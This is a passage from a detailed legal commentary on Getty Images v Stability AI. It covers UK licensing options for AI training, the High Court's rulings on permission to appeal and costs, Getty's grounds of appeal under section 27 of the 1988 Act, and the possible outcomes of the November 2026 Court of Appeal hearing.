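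The warning about withdrawal is more convincing against a licensing requirement than against a disclosure requirement, because publishing a summary of training data is much cheaper than licensing every item, and the larger developers already have to publish one for the EU. Either rule would need someone to enforce it, and ministers have declined to appoint a regulator.

A new exception for AI training would also affect claims over imported models. The test in section 27 is whether making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright. If Parliament allowed commercial training in the UK, making the model there often would not have infringed. Getty's argument about imports would then fail for any work the exception covered, even if the courts accepted Getty's reading of "infringing copy". The UK government expected an exception to leave secondary infringement unaffected, which is right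 for models that contain copies but overlooks the effect an exception would have under Getty's argument.

### Licensing

Almost no one who responded to the consultation wanted the government to set licence terms. Getty negotiates its own licences. It told ministers that it defines how customers may use its pictures for AI and divides the fees across the licensed content. Large copyright owners can negotiate licences themselves because one contract covers many works. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were discussing it. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had benefited individual creators and that the payments would be very small.

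In collective licensing, a society negotiates for its members, issues one licence for all their works, and distributes the income. UK societies represented more than 600,000 copyright owners in 2024–25 and paid them over £2.5 billion, but none yet offered a general licence for training generative AI. The Copyright Licensing Agency was developing one with societies for publishers and authors. With ministers' approval, a society can also license the works of non-members unless they opt out, but no such scheme was operating in the UK.

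Voluntary licences do not solve the territorial problem. A developer has little reason to pay a British collecting society for permission to train on pictures if it can copy them in a country where it believes it needs no permission. Some companies do pay for material such as current news or specialist collections that are not freely available online, but that is less help to a photographer whose pictures anyone can see on the web.

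A statutory licence would go further. The Indian government has proposed one that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed if they paid royalties for distribution to the owners. If the UK tied payment to the sale of AI services in the country, developers could not avoid paying by training elsewhere. But owners would lose the right to refuse, which many value more than the fee, and somebody would have to decide what each work was worth. A single photograph has so little influence on a model trained on billions of items that its share of the royalties might be a fraction of a penny.

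## December 2025 to November 2026: the appeal

Ministers have said that the High Court's interpretation of the 1988 Act will apply until the courts have considered the question further, so the next change to the law on imported models could come from the Court of Appeal. Getty needed permission to appeal and asked Mrs Justice Joanna Smith for it at a hearing on 16 and 17 December 2025. At the same hearing, she settled the terms of the final order and decided who should pay the costs of the case.

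### Permission for Getty but not for Stability

An English judge can give permission to appeal if the appeal has a real prospect of success or there is some other compelling reason to hear it. Smith thought Getty's copyright appeal met both tests. It depended on the meaning of a statute rather than on disputed evidence, and the answer could affect software in general as well as AI models. She did not say that all of Getty's grounds were good, but she saw no reason to "salami-slice" them, so she let Getty argue them all. Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file its appeal, according to CMS.

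Stability sought permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, but the judge refused it on all three grounds. Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, found it unsurprising that both sides wanted another hearing, given the novelty of the case and the stakes.

The first two challenged her findings of fact about what people in the UK had done with the model. Appeal courts rarely disturb such findings, and she said hers were neither wrong nor "rationally insupportable".

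The third was about the average consumer. Stability argued that a watermark has two purposes, to spoil the picture for anyone who has not paid and to show who owns the rights. It said that someone who throws the picture away because of the watermark is not looking at the mark as a customer would. The judge replied that there had been no evidence for this at trial and that a person could respond to both purposes at once. Stability also said it would be illogical for a user to think the watermark showed where the picture came from. She thought this assumed too much analysis by the average consumer.

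Stability's best point was probably its complaint about a message in Getty's customer records, apparently the one from the American user in October 2022. The judge had relied on the message as evidence of confusion, and Stability said it could be read differently. That may be true, but on appeal Stability would have had to show that no reasonable judge could have read it as she did.

Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal itself for permission. Taylor Wessing thought a ruling might clarify the risk of trade marks appearing in generated pictures, but that Stability might prefer not to have a Court of Appeal decision on the subject. If Stability did get permission, the court would also have to consider Getty's request to appeal on section 10(3), the claim about harm to its reputation, because Getty had asked to appeal on that point only if Stability could appeal too.

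### The terms of the order

Getty wanted the order to describe the claims it dropped at trial as "discontinued" rather than "dismissed". According to CMS, Getty feared that Stability would use the word "dismissed" in the American case to argue that a court had already decided the claims. The order, sealed on 5 January 2026 and quoted in CMS's case summary, dismisses the claims but adds that they "were fought to closing submissions and then abandoned". This should make it difficult for Stability to argue in California that the dismissal was a ruling on the merits.

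On trade marks, Stability undertook not to host, distribute or otherwise make v1.x and v2.x available. Getty wanted the order to carry a penal notice, a formal warning that disobedience can lead to punishment for contempt of court. The judge thought this "unnecessarily inflammatory". She said Stability knew what it had promised and had retired all the relevant versions. Getty also wanted the notice to warn third parties, but had served no evidence about who they were. The undertaking binds only Stability and does not affect copies of the models that people had already downloaded.

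### Who won, and who pays

The losing side in English litigation usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, so the judge had to decide who had won. Getty said it had won because it had obtained the undertaking and an inquiry into damages, which it expected to result in Stability paying it something. It cited a 2003 Court of Appeal decision that the surest sign of success in commercial litigation is who pays money to whom.

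Smith disagreed. Setting aside the undecided passing off claim, she counted one claim that Getty had won in part and four that it had lost or abandoned. Stability had avoided injunctions over Getty's copyright works and database, and over the import of Stable Diffusion. She rejected Getty's suggestion that the order about watermarks had been "the real prize", as this did not match how Getty had argued its case before and at the start of the trial.

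She did treat the trade mark claim separately, because Getty would have won it if it had brought nothing else. She awarded Getty 75% of its costs of that claim and deducted the rest for the issues on which it had failed. The two sides could not agree how much of the litigation had been about trade marks. Getty started at 26.3% and came down to 20.3%. Stability, which had counted paragraphs in the documents, started at 10.9% and went up to about 15%. The judge chose 17.5%, and the reduction in Stability's costs was therefore

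17.5% + (75% × 17.5%) ≈ 30.6%

The first 17.5% is what Stability spent on the trade mark claim and cannot recover. The second term is Getty's costs of the same claim, which Stability has to pay. Adding the two assumes that the sides spent similar amounts, which fits the report that each had spent more than £7 million.

Getty must pay the remaining 69.4% of Stability's costs, beginning with an interim payment of £4,395,656.89. If a costs judge allowed every item on a £7 million bill, Getty would owe about £4.9 million in total. Taylor Wessing called the trade mark victory "financially pyrrhic". Getty could recover some of the money through the damages inquiry, but Stability said Getty had never explained how it would calculate its loss. Getty denied this, and the judge expressed no view.

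### Getty's grounds of appeal

Taylor Wessing lists eight grounds, most of which concern the word "copy" or the word "making".

Getty argues that section 27 already clearly defines "infringing copy", and that this definition does not require the article to be a copy. It says the judge ignored the definition and used the meaning of "copy" from section 17 instead. It also says she misapplied two earlier cases, *G4S v G4S Trustees*, about pensions, and *Sony v Ball*, about a PlayStation chip.

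Getty says the judge never properly analysed the word "making", and that she looked only at the finished model and ignored its development. It disputes her view that making an intangible article means producing the record of the information. It also calls part of her reasoning circular, because she wrote that section 27 is not concerned with a process that ends in an article "which is not itself an infringing copy" when she had to decide whether the article was an infringing copy.

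She had already reasoned that an infringing copy must be a copy, and the sentence applies that conclusion to the training process. It is circular only when read alone, so Getty still has to defeat that earlier reasoning.

Getty's remaining ground is that she did not take account of its arguments about the purpose of the Act and the policy behind it.

### Whether the judge added a requirement to section 27

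The test in section 27(3) is whether making the imported article in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty complains that the judge added a condition that the article must at some point have contained the work. Getty can cite Lord Nicholls's principle, quoted in the High Court's judgment, that citizens should be able to rely on what they read in an Act.

Carpmaels & Ransford (2026), in *Getty v Stability AI: Infringing Copies and gen-AI Training*, base a further argument on the word "also" in section 27(3), which begins "An article is also an infringing copy if". The firm takes the word as a sign that the subsection is a separate and equal definition. That is correct, but it helps Getty little, because section 27(2), on articles made in the UK, uses almost the same test, that the article's "making constituted an infringement". The word "also" shows that imports are a second category,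 but not that an import can qualify with less copying than an article made in the UK.

Stability can reply, based on the same wording, that both subsections require the making to *constitute* an infringement, which is arguably stricter than requiring it to involve one. Burning a pirated disc is the same act as copying the film, whereas training a model involves copying photographs and then using them to calculate changes to the weights. On this view, only the copying infringes. Getty could answer that it is artificial to separate two steps that alternate thousands of times in a single process. This dispute seems closer to the statutory text than the one about the ordinary meaning of "copy", and accepting Stability's argument could allow the Court of Appeal to uphold the result without relying on section 17 or the pensions case.

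Getty can also argue that the judge read "article" broadly but "infringing copy" narrowly. She accepted that "article" should cover cloud storage, which nobody had in mind when the Act was passed in 1988, because this served the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners. Getty's reading of "infringing copy" would serve the same purpose.

Lord Wilberforce's warning about new technology, which the judge quoted, helps to explain the difference. He said courts should be far more cautious about extending an Act to something "different in kind or dimension" from what Parliament had in view. A film stored in the cloud is still a copy of the film, but a file of weights that stores no photographs is harder to compare with anything Parliament was dealing with in 1988.

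Stability can therefore argue that any extension is for Parliament. It can add that in 2025 the Commons rejected amendments in which peers tried to apply UK copyright rules to models trained abroad. But a vote in 2025 is a weak guide to what Parliament meant when it passed the 1988 Act. Getty also denies that it wants an extension, because it reads section 27(3) as having covered such articles from the start.

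### What counts as making a model

Carpmaels & Ransford think the judge's main mistake was her narrow view of "making". They compare training a model with baking a cake. Making a cake includes choosing, buying and mixing the ingredients as well as taking the sponge out of the oven, even though no one can get the ingredients back out afterwards. The firm argues that making the weights likewise includes the training, and therefore the copying of photographs.

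This is persuasive as a point about ordinary English, since most engineers would say that they made a model by training it. But a broad meaning of "making" would also cover a historian's photocopying of library books while she wrote her own, and few people would call her book an infringing copy.

If Getty answers that an article is an infringing copy when software computes it directly from copies, that rule would also cover a table of the average brightness of a million photographs, which contains nothing a photographer would recognise as her work.

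The judge's narrow meaning at least covers ordinary piracy, because producing the file of a pirated e-book reproduces the book.

Getty's complaint that the judge ignored the model's development helps it only if "making" includes the copying that took place alongside that development. Engineers save many unfinished versions of a model's weights during training, but on the agreed evidence those versions, like the final one, store none of Getty's photographs.

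### Another look at *Sony v Ball*

The judge and Getty relied on different parts of the same passage by Mr Justice Laddie. He wrote that section 27 points to "the instant of making of the copy" as crucial, and that one must decide whether an article infringes by reference to that moment. Getty can use this to argue that how an article was made determines whether it infringes. Stability can stress the words "of the copy", since Laddie was describing the making of a copy.

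He also wrote that an article that briefly contains a copy is an infringing copy. This makes containing a copy enough for infringement but doesn't show that an infringing article must contain one, so Getty has some reason to complain if the judge read it as a requirement. The best support for her view is still that the chip stopped being an infringing article when the game data disappeared.

None of this is likely to decide the appeal, since the Court of Appeal does not have to follow a High Court decision.

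*Sony v Ball* may be more useful to Stability on the other issue, whether an article has to be physical. The two sides in that case argued about whether a copy lasting a fraction of a second was too short-lived to be tangible, which would have made little sense if intangible copies also qualified. The judge in *Getty* acknowledged that they seemed to assume an infringing copy must be tangible, but she did not consider herself bound by an assumption that Laddie had never had to examine.

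### Whether the ruling rewards training abroad

Many critics care more about what developers will do next than about the wording. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the case that UK copyright law will not reach AI companies that train outside the UK. The UK's strict rule on copying within the country may therefore protect few photographers, since officials know of no frontier model being trained there.

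A photographer can sue where the copying took place, as Getty is doing in California. This is a reasonable option for a large company with registered American copyrights, but it is less help to a photographer who cannot afford a foreign lawsuit, or if American courts decide that the copying was fair use.

*Getty Images v Stability AI*, a post on the blog TechnoLlama, calls the UK's position ironic. The UK's narrow text and data mining exception gives more protection on paper, but the post argues that it is also why Getty could not sue there over the training. The post suggests that a more developer-friendly exception would bring training to the UK, and with it the chance to sue. But that exception would also make much of the training lawful, and photographers would lose the right to object to it unless a developer broke the exception's conditions, for example by ignoring an opt-out.

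Getty's reading of the Act would not remove the advantage of training abroad. According to Taylor Wessing, it would presumably leave web services on foreign servers unaffected, so Stability could get round a defeat by offering its model that way. This weakens Getty's policy argument, although its reading would at least stop developers from distributing the model weights.

### The hearing in November 2026

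Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026. A preview by Pinsent Masons described the appeal as a request to find Stability liable for infringing Getty's copyright in the UK.

Stability could ask the appeal court to uphold its victory on other grounds by filing a respondent's notice, which did not require permission. Taylor Wessing expected Stability to use the notice to argue again that an "article" must be tangible. The firm thought the court might well agree, particularly if the judges were willing to read the parliamentary debates that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had declined to consider.

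The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened in the case. The court lets an intervener, which is not a party, address questions that affect others. The BPI addressed training abroad and the limits of Getty's concession that the model stores none of its works.

Getty's concession matters to the music industry because music companies may have very different evidence. In Munich, GEMA persuaded a court that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, and it later won a similar case over music. If the Court of Appeal said generally that AI models do not contain their training material, developers would cite this against record companies that had never conceded it. The court can avoid this by stating clearly that it is ruling on the facts Getty accepted. Taylor Wessing expected the appeal to leave open whether Stable Diffusion stores copies, because Getty had never alleged that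 it does.

The Court of Appeal usually gives judgment one to two months after a hearing, according to Taylor Wessing. On that timing, judgment in this case would come between about the second week of December 2026 and the middle of January 2027.

### What each outcome would mean

The court could dismiss the appeal for more than one reason, and the reason would matter more to other copyright owners than the result. The table shows how three possible rulings would apply to files downloaded in the UK from a server abroad, assuming that copying the works in the UK would have infringed copyright.

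| Ruling | Model that has never contained the work | Model that has memorised the work | Pirated e-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty wins | Infringing copy | Infringing copy | Infringing copy |
| Getty loses because an infringing copy must be a copy | Not an infringing copy | Arguably an infringing copy | Infringing copy |
| Getty loses because an article must be physical | Not an infringing copy | Not an infringing copy | Not an infringing copy |

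The judge has already found that downloads by people in the UK count as importing the model and that Stability had the necessary knowledge, as Paul Weiss's commentary on the ruling notes. If Getty wins, the Court of Appeal could hold Stability liable without another trial on those points, unless Stability successfully challenges the findings. CMS expects that the consequences could include damages and an injunction against distributing such a model in the UK.

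The injunction would matter more for SD XL than for v2.x, which Stability has already undertaken not to make available. The copyright claim over v1.x would still fail because CompVis, not Stability, published the downloads.

Getty would also have to prove its rights in the pictures. The judge held that eight of the 14 sample licences were not exclusive under English law, and none of the grounds of appeal listed by Taylor Wessing challenges this. Getty could recover damages for photographs it owns or holds under a valid exclusive licence, but many contributors would have to join the claim or sue separately. A court would then have to value one photograph's contribution to a model trained on a very large number of them. According to Taylor Wessing, the trial did not explore the consequences of a finding of infringement in much depth.

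Other businesses could be liable too. Section 23 applies to anyone who possesses an infringing copy in the course of business and knows, or has reason to believe, that it is infringing. A London design studio that runs SD XL on its own computers might fall within it, though it had no part in the training. A Getty victory would make it much harder for the studio to rely on the High Court's ruling that the model was lawful to import. Companies that use a similar model through a foreign web service would not have the same problem, because they never possess the weights. A ruling for Getty would therefore most affect developers who publish their weights and businesses that download them.

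If the Court of Appeal agrees with the judge that an infringing copy must be a copy, developers can distribute a model in the UK without secondary liability for works it has never contained. They could still be liable to a claimant who proves that the model memorised its works. The result would be much the same if the court upheld only the judge's narrow meaning of "making".

A ruling that articles must be physical would have the widest effect, because no download could then count as secondary infringement. Copyright owners would have to rely on primary infringement, for example by arguing that each download makes a new copy in the UK. Taylor Wessing thinks the difficulty of the case makes the Court of Appeal more likely to hold that Parliament meant intangible infringements to fall under the primary rules.

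A claim of primary infringement would be adequate for the e-book and perhaps for a memorised song. It would not help Getty, because downloading weights that contain none of its photographs does not copy the photographs.

None of these rulings would affect the trade mark findings unless the Court of Appeal also let Stability challenge them. But a Getty victory could change who pays for the trial. The judge called Stability the overall winner partly because it had defeated the claim over importing the model, so Getty would have good reason to ask the court to reconsider the costs order.
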